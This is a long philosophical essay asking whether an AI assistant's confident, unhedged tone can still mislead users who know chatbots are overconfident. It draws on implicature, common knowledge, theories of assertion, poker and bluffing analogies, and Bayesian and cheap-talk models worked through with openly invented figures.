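# Whether a chatbot's confident tone can still mislead once its overconfidence is widely known

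## What is the argument, and what would make it succeed?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer most factual questions in a confident tone, stating the answer without hedges. Suppose a user asks one of them when the Humber Bridge, in the north of England, opened to traffic, and the assistant replies that it opened in 1978. The correct year is 1981. The reply doesn't include "I think" or "around", and the assistant would have worded the correct date the same way.

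The user takes from the reply both a date and the impression that whoever supplied it had good grounds for it. That impression comes from long experience with people. A neighbour who only half remembered the opening would have said "late seventies, I think", so when a neighbour names a year, listeners assume that he remembers it or has looked it up. The reader of a typed answer has little besides its wording to go on. In HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Clara Colombatto, a psychologist who studies how people attribute confidence to machines, lists tone of voice, facial expression and posture among the cues by which people show how sure they are, and points out that AI systems often lack them.

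The implied confidence of an answer is how sure the assistant sounds when it doesn't say how sure it is, as is usually the case. UC Irvine (2025), announcing a study of how language models communicate uncertainty, noted that ChatGPT and similar tools do not automatically say how confident they are. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist who worked on the study, thinks this can mislead users because the responses often come across as confidently wrong.

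Whether a confident tone misleads depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person who gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers gets about seventy of them right. An unhedged answer has no number attached, but readers can infer one. If they take a confident tone to mean about 95% sure, and answers in that tone are right 75% of the time (both figures are invented), the implied confidence is twenty points too high. An answer carries a misleading implication when it implies more confidence than its chance of being right warrants. A wrong answer doesn't necessarily do this, because someone who is justifiably 95% sure is still wrong one time in twenty, and the Humber Bridge reply could be one of those times. A correct answer can also carry a misleading implication if it was a lucky guess stated as a certainty.

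The argument does not depend on intent. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the most widely accepted definition of lying as making a statement one does not believe with the intention that someone else believe it. A stopped clock has no intentions, so it cannot lie in this sense, but it can still mislead people about the time.

### The steps

Complaints about chatbots sounding sure when they are wrong are now common. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from 2026, describes inaccurate answers in "polished, hyper-confident language". A reader of many such reports might reasonably doubt that the tone still misleads anyone. If everybody knows that assistants sound sure about everything, then nobody learns anything from their sounding sure, and an unhedged answer such as "1978" means no more than "1978, for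 what it's worth".

Philosophers of language have a name for what is supposed to happen here. Cancellation is the removal of something an utterance would normally convey, either by added words or by the context. "I ate some of the biscuits" normally conveys that the speaker left a few, and "in fact I ate them all" takes that away without contradicting the first sentence. With an assistant there are no added words, so the context has to do the job, and the relevant bit of context is the users' knowledge. Laid out in full, the cancellation argument runs:

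1. A tone misleads only if hearers take it as a sign of confidence.
2. Hearers take it as a sign of confidence only if they expect tone to vary with confidence.
3. Users know that assistants sound sure regardless of accuracy.
4. So users do not take an assistant's tone as a sign of its confidence.
5. So the tone cannot mislead them.

"Tone" covers written wording here as well as the sound of a voice.

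### Wording that fools nobody

The argument is appealing mostly because everyday speech is full of exaggerations that nobody takes literally, such as a colleague saying "I'm starving" at noon. Academic references are a closer analogy to chatbots. In a field where every referee calls every candidate outstanding, an experienced committee learns nothing from the word, however warmly the referee puts it, and looks elsewhere for information about the candidate.

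The classic example is the polite closing of a letter. Immanuel Kant asked whether it is a lie to sign oneself someone's obedient servant, and observed that the formula deceives no one. AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer questions from the public, places this discussion in section 9 of the "Doctrine of Virtue", the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. In the same passage, an author asks a reader for an opinion of his book. The reader can answer with a stock phrase, perhaps that he enjoyed it, and most people know how little such phrases commit anyone to. But the philosopher answering on the site imagines an author so eager for confirmation that he hears the phrase as praise for the quality of the work. Kant left that question open. So a formula can be empty for almost everyone and still mislead a hearer who badly wants it to be true, and people who ask an assistant questions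 often do want an answer.

The letter formula also depends on what the writer and the reader know about each other. A reader may know that "your obedient servant" is an empty phrase but suspect that the writer learned his English from a very old manual and doesn't know this. She may then wonder whether he means it. The two of them lack common knowledge that the phrase is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains the term with the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. If each student has found this out privately, the students have only mutual knowledge, because each knows it but may believe that no one else does. When one student says it aloud, each knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on without end.

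News reports about overconfident chatbots mostly spread private knowledge, since a reader learns about chatbots but not much about what other people have learned. It is less clear whether this matters. A user deciding whether to believe a date can ignore the tone regardless of what anyone else knows, much as she can ignore a barometer she knows is stuck. But her private knowledge may not be enough if flat wording works like the letter formula, as an exchange in which each party allows for what the other understands. Paul Grice, who introduced the philosophical notion of cancellation, thought of conversation in roughly this way. The argument is safest if the overconfidence is common knowledge, because that is enough on either view.

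Poker is a bad example for the cancellation argument, although it looks like another case of harmless pretence. Albert Carr defended bluffing in business by comparing business to a card game; Lee, in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, quotes his remark that no one expects poker players to follow the ethics of the pulpit. That is true, but bluffs still work because players with strong hands also bet high. A high bet therefore remains some evidence of a strong hand, even when everyone at the table knows that everyone bluffs. The players' shared understanding settles whether the loser has a right to complain, but it doesn't stop him from believing the bluff. For the cancellation argument to succeed, readers must treat an assistant's tone like the close of a letter and see no connection between it and confidence. If users know only that the tone is sometimes unreliable, it can still mislead them,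 as a bluff can mislead poker players.

### What each step needs

Step 1, that a tone misleads only as a sign of confidence, is close to true by definition if "misleads" means "carries a misleading implication". It is less obvious if "misleads" covers every way unhedged wording could lead someone into error. For instance, an unhedged sentence is easier to remember than a hedged one, so a user might remember "1978" long after forgetting where she got it, without ever having judged how sure the assistant was. Conceptual work can fix the definition, but to find out whether unhedged wording has such effects, researchers would need experiments that ask readers separately how confident the assistant seemed and whether they believed the answer.

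Step 2 makes a psychological claim, although it can look like a logical one. It assumes that how people interpret a sign depends on what they expect, but people don't always respond in line with their considered expectations. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. Confident speech might work the same way. A lifetime of listening to people could give a user the habit of hearing flat statements as informed ones, and that habit might persist even if she knows chatbots are overconfident. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that keep the answer fixed and change only its wording, preferably with participants who already expect the wording to be uninformative.

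Step 3 claims both that assistants sound equally sure when right and when wrong, and that users know this. Researchers can check the first claim by comparing the wording of correct and incorrect answers, and the second with surveys. The surveys have to ask whether chatbots sound just as sure when they are wrong, because a user can agree that chatbots make mistakes without agreeing to that. Since step 3 says "regardless," the first claim would fail if an assistant hedged only now and then, but mostly when it was about to be wrong. Its unhedged answers would then be some evidence that it was right, and users who ignored the difference would lose information. Trent Cash, a researcher on a study of chatbots' confidence, suggests in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that users might ask a chatbot how confident it is. He says that although the chatbot may judge this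 badly, an admission of low confidence is a good sign that they can't trust the answer.

The argument also slips from confidence to accuracy between steps 2 and 3. Cash compares one chatbot, which was bad at the drawing game Pictionary without knowing it, to a friend who swears he is great at pool and never makes a shot. People who know this friend still take his tone as a sign of confidence, but they no longer take his confidence as a sign of skill. If users see assistants the same way, step 4 is false as it stands, because they do take the tone as a sign of the assistant's confidence. They may still avoid believing the wrong date.

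A defender can repair this by restating the steps in terms of whether hearers take the tone as a reason to think the answer is right. The pool player's friends and the reader of the formal letter then count as the same kind of case, because neither lets the wording affect what they believe about the matter at hand. This version of the argument is about discounting, which means giving the confident tone less weight, or none, when judging an answer. Its defender concedes that an assistant may still seem surer than it should. I think the repair is worth making, and it is probably what most people who make the argument in conversation mean.

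Even in the repaired argument, step 4 follows only if users apply what they know while reading an answer. Someone can say in a survey that chatbots sound sure about everything, then copy a date from a chatbot's answer onto a form without questioning it. Experiments on warnings can help test whether users apply this knowledge, as can studies that follow people as they encounter an assistant's errors, provided that both record how participants use particular answers as well as what they say about assistants in general.

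The word "cannot" in the last step is stronger than anything in the earlier steps. If those steps hold, the tone does not mislead users who know the chatbot is overconfident, for as long as that remains true. Developers could train a new assistant to hedge when it is likely to be wrong, and users who had learned to ignore tone would then be relying on outdated knowledge.

### Nobody, few, or only the careless

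People who use the argument also do not always mean the same group by "them" in step 5. Some mean that the tone misleads nobody. That claim is false if even one user assumes the assistant checked its Humber Bridge reply, so it requires step 3 to hold for every user, including people using an assistant for the first time.

The claim that the tone misleads few people is much easier to defend. It is a claim about proportions, so single examples can't establish or refute it. Testing it requires a sample that resembles the actual users, including beginners, and a figure for "few". If a service had 100 million users and its tone misled one in fifty, it would mislead two million people.

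A defender under pressure may say that the tone misleads only people who should have known better. This concedes that the tone misleads some people, who could be most users. Experiments can show what users know and how easily they could have learned it, but not what they ought to have known. Carr's poker analogy is relevant because he argued that players who know the game have no grievance. The Theology of Work Project, which writes about business ethics from a Christian standpoint, replies that business is not a game, because not everyone is at the table by choice. Someone who searches for the bridge and finds an AI-written summary above the results could reply similarly, since she never chose to consult an assistant and may not know that she has.

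## When does shared knowledge cancel what a way of speaking conveys?

Paul Grice thought that people convey much more in conversation than they say. Listeners work out the rest by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Grice called this unstated content "implicature" and noticed that it can disappear in two ways.

Explicit cancellation uses added words, as when a speaker says she ate some of the biscuits and then adds that she ate them all. In contextual cancellation, the situation stops the suggestion from arising, without any added words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of implicature, gives obvious understatement as an example. If two people are standing in a flooded kitchen and one remarks that there's some water on the floor, the other doesn't conclude that part of the floor is dry.

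An assistant could explicitly cancel what its confident tone conveys by giving the date of the Humber Bridge and adding that it would have sounded just as sure of a wrong one. The notice near many services' text boxes that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't do this, because it covers every answer equally and doesn't mention tone. Passengers still rely on the departure times in a railway timetable, even when it carries a notice that times may change. So the cancellation argument has to rely on contextual cancellation.

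An implicature passes Grice's test for contextual cancellation if the same words wouldn't carry it in some other situation. The implication of confidence passes easily. For example, a quiz show contestant who has admitted that she is guessing can answer "1760" without seeming sure. But this shows only that flat wording sometimes implies no confidence. The defender of the argument has to show that it implies none in a particular conversation, where a user has just asked an assistant about a bridge.

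Whether shared knowledge cancels what a way of speaking conveys depends on what the speaker and hearer share. Goldberg, in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, uses Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's notion of mutual belief, which is close to common knowledge. Speaker and hearer both believe something, and each expects the other to take it into account and to expect the same in return. A belief can be widespread without being mutual in this sense. Most people in a Yorkshire village may know that "not bad" is the baker's highest praise, but a visitor who doesn't know this will be disappointed to hear it about her cake.

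The same goes for assistants. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten users know that assistants sound sure regardless of accuracy, and that half of those who know this assume that the people who build assistants allow for this knowledge. A survey would find that the overconfidence was common knowledge in the everyday sense that nearly everybody had heard of it. Yet the conditions for mutual belief would fail in more than half of all conversations, even if assistants could meet the conditions that apply to them.

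### Philosophers who argue for what they do not believe

The best precedent for the cancellation argument comes from philosophy seminars. Philosophers state flatly that free will is an illusion, or that numbers don't exist, to colleagues who know the arguments and think the opposite. Goldberg calls such a dispute a systematic peer disagreement. The opponents regard one another as about equally competent and equally familiar with the evidence. Their dispute belongs to a wider web of disputes, each side has a following, and neither has given way after long argument. Goldberg holds that it is then unreasonable to think anyone's belief on the matter is justified. A reasonable philosopher therefore doesn't quite believe her own view, and she seems insincere whenever she states it.

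Goldberg starts from Grice's rule that speakers shouldn't say things for which they lack adequate evidence. How much evidence is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and Goldberg thinks the participants' mutual beliefs set the standard. Someone who announces a theorem in logic should have something close to a proof, because everyone involved believes that logicians establish things by proof. Nobody expects a proof in ethics, and in a long-running dispute hearers expect only that the speaker regards her view as defensible and will defend it. She may think it only slightly more likely than not, but her flat statement doesn't mislead her colleagues, because they never expected her to believe it outright.

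The cancellation argument needs this pattern, in which flat wording conveys less confidence solely because of what the parties know about one another's practice. But the wording still conveys some confidence. On Goldberg's account, a philosopher who has no case for her view, or no intention of defending it, is still insincere. If an assistant's users made the same adjustment, a flat "1978" might convey only that the assistant had some support for the date. An assistant that had made the date up would still mislead those users.

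The purpose of the conversation can also have the opposite effect. When both parties know that the hearer has a practical task and is relying on the speaker for information, Goldberg counts evidence as adequate only if it makes acting on the information reasonable. His example is telling someone who needs directions that the Empire State Building is at 34th Street and Fifth Avenue. The person asking expects the speaker to know. Someone who asks an assistant for a date is usually in the same position. A defender can reply that if the speaker and the person asking for directions both knew that people in this city always guess, the person asking would expect a guess. That's right, but both would have to know this, and each would have to count on the other knowing it.

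Strangers usually can't rely on shared knowledge to cancel what a way of speaking conveys. Goldberg argues that when a speaker and hearer have few mutual beliefs, the speaker can't tell what the hearer will do with the information, so she has to meet the standard of a demanding hearer. He therefore calls knowledge the "default setting" for assertion, and other standards apply only where the parties share enough to change it. An assistant asked "When did the Humber Bridge open?" can't tell from those words whether the user is an engineer who distrusts chatbots or a child doing homework.

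Some philosophers would reject this default. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion Is Weak* that people make flat statements on little evidence all the time and do nothing wrong. In one of their cases, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who will win, a colleague says "It'll be Claire". This seems a good answer, although it has only a one in four chance of being right. The quiz contestant example comes from the same paper. If flat statements are generally this weak, an unhedged answer implies little confidence to begin with, and the defender has much less to cancel.

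The cases don't carry over easily to questions of record, though. Most of them concern the future, and Mandelkern and Dorst point out that people discussing the future usually assume little certainty is available. The contestant has just said that she doesn't know. But an informed speaker can know the date a bridge opened, and a user has no comparable reason to expect a guess. Another of their examples should worry the defender. A child asks how the dinosaurs died out, and a parent replies that a meteor twenty miles wide struck the Earth. It may be fine for a parent who isn't fully confident to say this, but the child could easily come away thinking that scientists have measured the meteor.

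Montgomery, in *Assertion*, a review of Goldberg's book of that name, accepts the seminar case but explains it differently. Goldberg's book describes a philosopher called Yang who defends her thesis to a roomful of peers, some of whom hold opposing views. Montgomery thinks that the ordinary standard for assertion, which he takes to be knowledge, still applies to her, but that other considerations outweigh it. He models this on W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties at once, which can conflict. If repaying a debt would harm a poor man's family, he may be right to put his family first, but he still owes the money. Similarly, Yang falls short of the standard for assertion but is still justified, all things considered, in asserting her thesis.

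Yang's colleagues know how seminars work, so she misleads nobody on either account. The accounts differ when hearers know less. Montgomery also describes a parent who tells her son, to build his confidence, that his crayon drawing is the most magnificent work of art she has ever seen. She doesn't believe it, but Montgomery thinks she is justified in saying it. Her remark can boost the boy's confidence only if he takes it seriously, so a statement can be both justified and misleading. There may be good reasons for an assistant to answer without hedging, for instance that hedged answers are longer and harder to use, but such reasons wouldn't show that its tone misleads nobody. The defender needs Goldberg's account to show that, because on his account hearers stop expecting speakers to know what they assert.

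The example of the quiz contestant gives Goldberg some support. If the ordinary standard still applied to her and the quiz rules merely outweighed it, there should still be something wrong with her guess, as there is with the unpaid debt, but it's hard to find any fault in it.

Philosophers of science have used a similar idea to explain research papers. A scientist reporting a new drug trial often sets aside older results because her expert readers know them and can weigh the new one against them. She may write that the drug appears highly effective while privately doubting that it works. Her colleagues understand her to mean that this trial, taken alone, points that way. A patient who finds the paper online may take the same sentence as the overall medical view. The scientist has misjudged her audience, and if she could have foreseen readers like him, she had a reason to hedge. An assistant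 that anyone can use regularly has readers who, like the patient, lack the experts' background knowledge.

### Players who know the game

Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article comparing business to poker relies more openly on shared knowledge. According to the Theology of Work Project, the reasoning is that bluffing isn't deception, and is therefore acceptable, because everyone knows the rules of the game. A buyer who says she can't possibly go above £10,000 has told the seller nothing about her real limit, because he knows buyers talk like this and she knows he knows.

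According to the project, everyone clearly knows the rules in some settings, such as when a defendant pleads not guilty. A court treats the plea as a requirement that the prosecution prove its case, not as the defendant's account of what happened. Nobody accuses a defendant who is later convicted of having misled the judge by pleading not guilty.

Haggling is a better model for an assistant's answer because it shows how one part of a remark can lose its force while the rest keeps it. A trader in a tourist market says that forty is his lowest price and that at forty his children will go hungry. An experienced tourist treats forty as a real offer and ignores the plea about his children. The defender of the cancellation argument wants users to treat an answer of "1978" the same way, so that they consider the date and ignore the confident tone. This is coherent, and some tourists do manage to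 ignore the plea, but others feel guilty and pay forty.

The poker analogy is weaker when people don't know that bluffing is expected. Everyone who learns poker learns that people bluff. László Mérő used game theory and Kantian ethics to argue that bluffing is permissible in everyday life as well. *The Moral Poker Face* objects that his argument requires people to know that bluffing is part of the game, and that in everyday settings they don't.

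Business itself may not be much closer to poker. A lecturer's outline of the article, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, lists among its factual claims that many or most business people accept practices of this kind. That is enough for a generalisation about business, but it doesn't show that a particular couple buying their first home know what an estate agent means by "another very interested party". *Of Dice and Men* criticises Carr for confusing business as a whole with business as one participant sees it. The cancellation argument makes the same mistake when it moves from "people know that chatbots sound sure" to "this user knows".

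Poker players also expect to face opponents. Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, separates dealings in a market, where people compete, from dealings inside an organisation, where cooperative norms apply, and criticises business ethicists for often imposing a single code on both. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of an event treats it more like a colleague than a competitor, because she starts by presuming that it is trying to help. To discount its tone she has to set part of that presumption aside, whereas a poker player has no such presumption about an opponent.

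Goldberg's seminar and Carr's card table thus both work because everyone present is a participant and every participant has learned the practice. Philosophers spend years learning it, and poker players learn the rules before they bet. Neither example covers a sixth-former who wanders into Yang's talk and hears that free will is an illusion, and she may go home and report that philosophers have proved it. A person can join a conversation with an assistant just by typing a question, which doesn't teach her how to read the tone of the reply.

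Users also pass the assistant's answers on to other people. A user who discounts the assistant's tone may paste "The Humber Bridge opened to traffic in 1978" into an email to a colleague. The colleague reads an unqualified statement from someone he trusts. He wasn't party to any understanding between the user and the assistant, and he may not know that an assistant was involved.

### Implicature or evidence

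Both precedents assume that confidence is part of what a speaker communicates by speaking without hedging. But hearers might instead detect it, as they might detect a cold from a hoarse voice. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, defines an implicature as content that a speaker intentionally implies without stating. In his example, Benjamin asks Amelia whether she is having some of the chocolate cake, and she says that she's on a diet, implying that she won't have any. Suppose that Amelia blushes as she answers, and Benjamin concludes that she has already eaten a slice. She hasn't implied this, but her blush is evidence that Benjamin can use whether or not she wants him to.

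People can agree to change what a phrase implicates, but not what something is evidence of. Amelia and Benjamin could have a running joke in which "I'm on a diet" means "a large slice, please", and between them the words would convey exactly that. But if Amelia blushes only when she is embarrassed, her blush is evidence of embarrassment whatever they have agreed. If a skin condition keeps her cheeks red all day, the colour was never evidence of embarrassment, even if everyone she met took it that way. It stops misleading Benjamin as soon as he stops drawing conclusions from it, and not before, whether or not they have an understanding about it.

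The confident tone is arguably an implicature. A reader who sees an unhedged date can reason that a cooperative speaker who was unsure would have written "around 1978", so this speaker must be sure. Grice thought listeners work out implicatures this way. Speakers also sometimes choose unhedged wording in order to sound certain, as a doctor might with a frightened patient.

A speaker can cancel the "not all" implied by "some" with a few words, but can't so easily cancel the confidence implied by a flat statement. "I ate some of the biscuits; in fact I ate them all" sounds normal, while "The bridge opened in 1978, but I don't know that it did" sounds very odd. Mandelkern and Dorst find that people can't comfortably state something and add that they don't know it, even when the statement is a guess or prediction. They deny that this shows that flat statements require knowledge, but the contrast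 with "some" holds whatever the right explanation is.

Allott's definition raises another difficulty because it includes intention. A person who tells a friend when a bridge opened usually intends to communicate the date. Her confidence shows in how she speaks, much as her accent does, without her trying to communicate it. It is unclear whether an assistant has any intentions, but users still draw conclusions from its tone. Treating the tone as evidence avoids this problem because evidence doesn't require intention. This is the safer reading for assistants, even if human speech involves both evidence and intended communication.

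This reading also explains why hearers can learn something about human speakers from their flat statements. Shapiro, in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, describes a view, going back to C. S. Peirce, that someone who asserts a falsehood loses some of her reputation for truthfulness. People don't generally run that risk unless they believe what they are saying and have good reason to. A flat statement from a neighbour is therefore some evidence that he knows. An assistant doesn't hold back a doubtful date to protect its reputation, so users lack this reason to trust its tone. A user who understood this would have grounds for ignoring the tone, though she would still have to act on them.

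If tone is evidence, the cancellation argument is easier to make in one respect, because it no longer needs common knowledge. The tone is then like the stuck barometer and unlike the letter formula. But the argument is also harder to defend, because its defender can no longer say that a user who still hears confidence has misunderstood what the chatbot conveyed. If she accepts "1978" more readily because the sentence has no hedges, the tone has affected her belief, even if she knows it shouldn't. Mathematical models of signalling deal with the separate question of what she could still work out after ignoring the tone.

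So step 4 of the argument, that users don't take the tone as a sign of confidence, can't follow from the conversational context alone. It also depends on how users process the tone as they read.

### Deceiving nobody and doing nothing wrong

Bald-faced lies cast doubt on the common inference that if the tone deceives nobody, there is nothing wrong with it. In a standard example, a college dean has watched film of a student copying in an exam, and the student knows that he has. She also knows that he never punishes anyone who doesn't confess, so she tells him, "I did not cheat." She can't hope to deceive him. Many philosophers still count what she says as a lie, which means rejecting the widely accepted definition on which a liar must intend to be believed. Even people who would rather keep that definition tend to think that she has done something wrong.

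The example doesn't apply directly to assistants. The student says something she knows is false, whereas an assistant's confident answer may well be true, and an overconfident tone isn't itself a false statement. But the example does show that a flat assertion can be objectionable for reasons other than deception.

Commitment accounts of assertion offer an explanation. On these accounts, a person who asserts something commits herself to its truth, and the commitment consists in what others may then hold her to. Peirce's model was the affidavit, a written statement sworn before a magistrate. Whoever signs one accepts bad consequences if it turns out to be false. Peirce thought everyday assertion worked the same way, with reputation at stake instead of legal penalties. Shapiro calls this a liability account.

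Shapiro prefers Robert Brandom's version, which makes the commitment a matter of giving reasons. Someone who asserts that the bridge opened in 1978 entitles others to repeat it, and if anyone challenges her appropriately, she has to justify the claim, deal with the challenge or take the claim back. Her commitment lasts until she withdraws it. To show how this differs from Peirce's account, Shapiro uses the example of a detective who says he'll eat his hat if Smith isn't guilty. If someone produces apparent proof of Smith's innocence, the detective has to answer it or eat his hat. But if someone merely asks why he suspects Smith, he seems free to reply, "Just wait and you'll see." A person who had flatly asserted Smith's guilt would owe an answer, and it is hard to explain why on Peirce's account.

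Neither version requires anyone to believe the speaker. A notorious liar who swears an affidavit is liable for it even if the magistrate ignores it. Likewise, the student's denial stays on the record even though the dean is privately certain it is false. By the same reasoning, if an assistant's unhedged answers carry commitments, those commitments remain after users learn to distrust its tone.

A different kind of common knowledge could cancel these commitments. They depend on a social practice, and people can share an understanding that certain words don't count. Someone who signed a letter "your obedient servant" took on no duty to serve, because writer and reader both knew the phrase created no obligation. Users have instead learned that assistants are often wrong and sound sure anyway, which is also what the magistrate knows about the liar. An unqualified answer would become an empty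 formula only if people stopped expecting an assistant to support or correct what it has said, and users who ask "Are you sure?" evidently still expect that.

None of this is evidence that the tone misleads anyone. A speaker can break a commitment even if her audience never believed her. So someone who defends the cancellation argument can accept all of Brandom's account and still hold that the tone fools no one, but can't also claim that no one has grounds for complaint.

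### Whether an assistant asserts anything

Applying commitments and standards for assertion to a chatbot assumes that it can assert things, which philosophers dispute. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think there is a serious case that some of the output of current chatbots is genuine assertion, but also that the objections are weighty. Each position in the dispute affects the cancellation argument differently.

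If chatbots do assert, Goldberg's account applies to them, and so does his default. An assistant and a stranger have little mutual belief, so a flat answer will imply knowledge unless something in the exchange changes that. Brandom's obligations apply too, but an assistant that withdraws "1978" when one user challenges it may give the same date to the next user, which we wouldn't count as a retraction if a person did it.

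Williams and Bayne also examine two compromises and find neither satisfactory. One appeals to proxy assertion, in which one party speaks for another, as a press officer does for a minister. If a chatbot spoke for the company that runs it, the relevant mutual belief would be between the company and the user. The company certainly knows that its product sounds surer than it should, which would give the defender half of what they need. But the company addresses millions of people at once and knows very little about what any one of them understands.

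The other compromise is fictionalism, which treats a chatbot's assertions as part of a make-believe. This would suit the defender best. When an actor shouts that the castle is on fire, the audience doesn't run, because everybody knows they are watching a play. But fictionalism would work only for users who thought they were playing along, and someone who asks an assistant whether he can take two medicines together really wants to know.

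Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make proto-assertions, a category they draw from how assertion develops in humans. They don't apply it to tone, but the comparison with children suggests how it might apply. When a three-year-old announces that there is a tiger in the garden, her parents aren't alarmed, because they hold her to a lower standard than an adult and have adjusted to how she talks. Another three-year-old, who hasn't adjusted, may refuse to go outside. If an assistant's unhedged answers are proto-assertions, how much confidence they convey will again depend on how well the listener knows the speaker.

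The remaining possibility is that chatbots assert nothing, so their answers carry no commitments or implicatures. Even then, their tone can mislead users. A bathroom scale asserts nothing either, but one that always displays weight to a tenth of a kilogram will give its owner too much faith in the last digit, even if she doesn't suppose that the scale meant anything by it. Similarly, a chatbot's tone will keep misleading a user for as long as she lets it affect how far she believes the answer.

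## What can a user who ignores the tone still work out?

A user who ignores an assistant's tone must judge its answers by what else she knows. Suppose she knows only that the assistant always sounds sure and that it is right on 70% of the questions people like her ask. The figures in these examples are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The assistant tells her that the Humber Bridge opened in 1978, and she wants to know how much to trust that answer.

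Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. It multiplies the odds before the evidence came in by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong. Here the starting odds that the answer is right are 70 to 30, and the user's evidence is that the answer sounds sure. This assistant always sounds sure, whether it is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 70%.

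Another user reads the chatbot's reply as he would read a note from a neighbour, expecting the writer to sound sure on 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and the neighbour would sound sure on 630 of those and on 90 of the 300 wrong ones. So 630 of the neighbour's 720 sure answers, or 87.5%, would be right. The user's arithmetic is correct for the neighbour, but he has applied the result to a chatbot that sounds sure at different rates.

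If 60% of users are like the first and 40% are like the second, average belief is 77%, seven points too high. This average understates the error of the 40%, who are 17.5 points too trusting, because the other 60% are exactly right. The average can even be correct when every user is wrong. If the 60% overreacted to stories about chatbots and their belief dropped to about 58%, the average would be 70%, the true figure.

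A user who only partly corrects for a chatbot's overconfidence will still trust its sure answers too much. For example, she might hear that assistants often sound sure when they are wrong, and take "often" to mean 60% of the time. She would then think a sure answer is right in 700 cases out of 880, or 79.5%, which is nearly ten points too high.

Ignoring the tone also doesn't correct a wrong estimate of how often the assistant is right. A user who ignores the wording but believes the assistant is right nine times in ten will give "1978" a 90% chance, which makes her more trusting than the man who treats it like a neighbour. She trusts the answer too much, even though the tone hasn't misled her.

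### An assistant that hedges now and then

Now suppose the assistant sounds sure on 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and hedges on the rest. It is still right 70% of the time. The table compares it with the other two speakers, each answering 1,000 questions.

| Speaker | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong | Sure answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
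|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 630 | 90 | 70 | 210 | 87.5% | 25% |
| Assistant that always sounds sure | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 70% | none given |
| Assistant that sometimes hedges | 665 | 240 | 35 | 60 | 73.5% | 36.8% |

When this assistant sounds sure, the chance that its answer is right rises only from 70% to 73.5%. When it hedges, the chance falls to 36.8%, because a hedge is four times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one. A user who ignores the tone stays at 70% in both cases, and so is 33 points too trusting whenever the assistant hedges. The man who treats the assistant like a neighbour does better on those answers, because his estimate of 25% is closer to 36.8%.

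The difference matters when she decides what to look up. If she checks the 95 hedged answers, she finds 60 mistakes, whereas she can expect to find only 28 or 29 by checking 95 answers at random. Either way she misses most of the 300 mistakes, 240 of which the assistant states flatly. With this assistant, she should take the hedges seriously and give a confident tone very little weight, rather than ignore the tone altogether.

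### Common facts and obscure ones

In the second variation, the assistant again always sounds sure, but it gets two kinds of questions. Half are about common facts, which it gets right 95% of the time, and half are about obscure facts, which it gets right 45% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 70%.

The user who ignores the tone and gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is still well calibrated overall, but her estimate is 25 points too low for every common answer and 25 points too high for every obscure one. If she acts on any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong, she will act on all of them, including 500 obscure answers of which 275 are wrong.

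Fully discounting the tone can therefore correct a user's calibration on average, but it doesn't help her tell which answers are wrong. She knows only that about 300 of the 1,000 are. If she checks 100 at random, she can expect to find 30 errors. If she could tell which questions were obscure and chose her 100 only from those, she could expect to find 55.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, can be used to compare the two kinds of improvement. It is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave each answer of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Giving every answer 87.5% scores 0.241, giving every answer 70% scores 0.210, and giving common answers 95% and obscure ones 45% scores 0.148. With these figures, learning to ignore the tone improves the score by about half as much as then learning which answers are less reliable.

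A neighbour would have hedged more on obscure questions, so his tone would have helped the user identify them. With the assistant, she has to guess which questions are obscure, and that takes some knowledge of the subject.

### Messages that carry no information

Economists have studied this problem for decades under the name "cheap talk", meaning talk that affects the speaker only through how listeners respond. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains it with a job applicant called Sally. A company wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally also wants the job that suits her, the company can believe what she says about her ability. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1 again, so her claim gives the company no reason to change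 what it believed before she spoke.

Farrell and Rabin also describe a "babbling equilibrium", in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores them. Neither has a reason to change, given what the other is doing. Such an equilibrium always exists, whatever the speaker wants, and in some situations there is no better one. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a speaker who always wants the same response, like a salesman who wants every customer to buy.

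Most real talk falls between full honesty and babble. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when a speaker's and a listener's interests differ somewhat, the speaker in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. The closer their interests, the more the listener can learn. A speaker with only one range conveys nothing. The assistant that sometimes hedges has two ranges, one for its confident tone and one for its hedged tone, but they overlap heavily.

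These models show what a perfectly rational listener ends up believing. Farrell and Rabin think people start from the usual meaning of the words, rather than treating them as noise, and then judge how credible it is, partly by asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. For an unhedged sentence, the usual meaning includes something like "this speaker knows". To end up 70% confident, a user has to discard that part completely, and asking what the assistant wants her to believe may not help her much.

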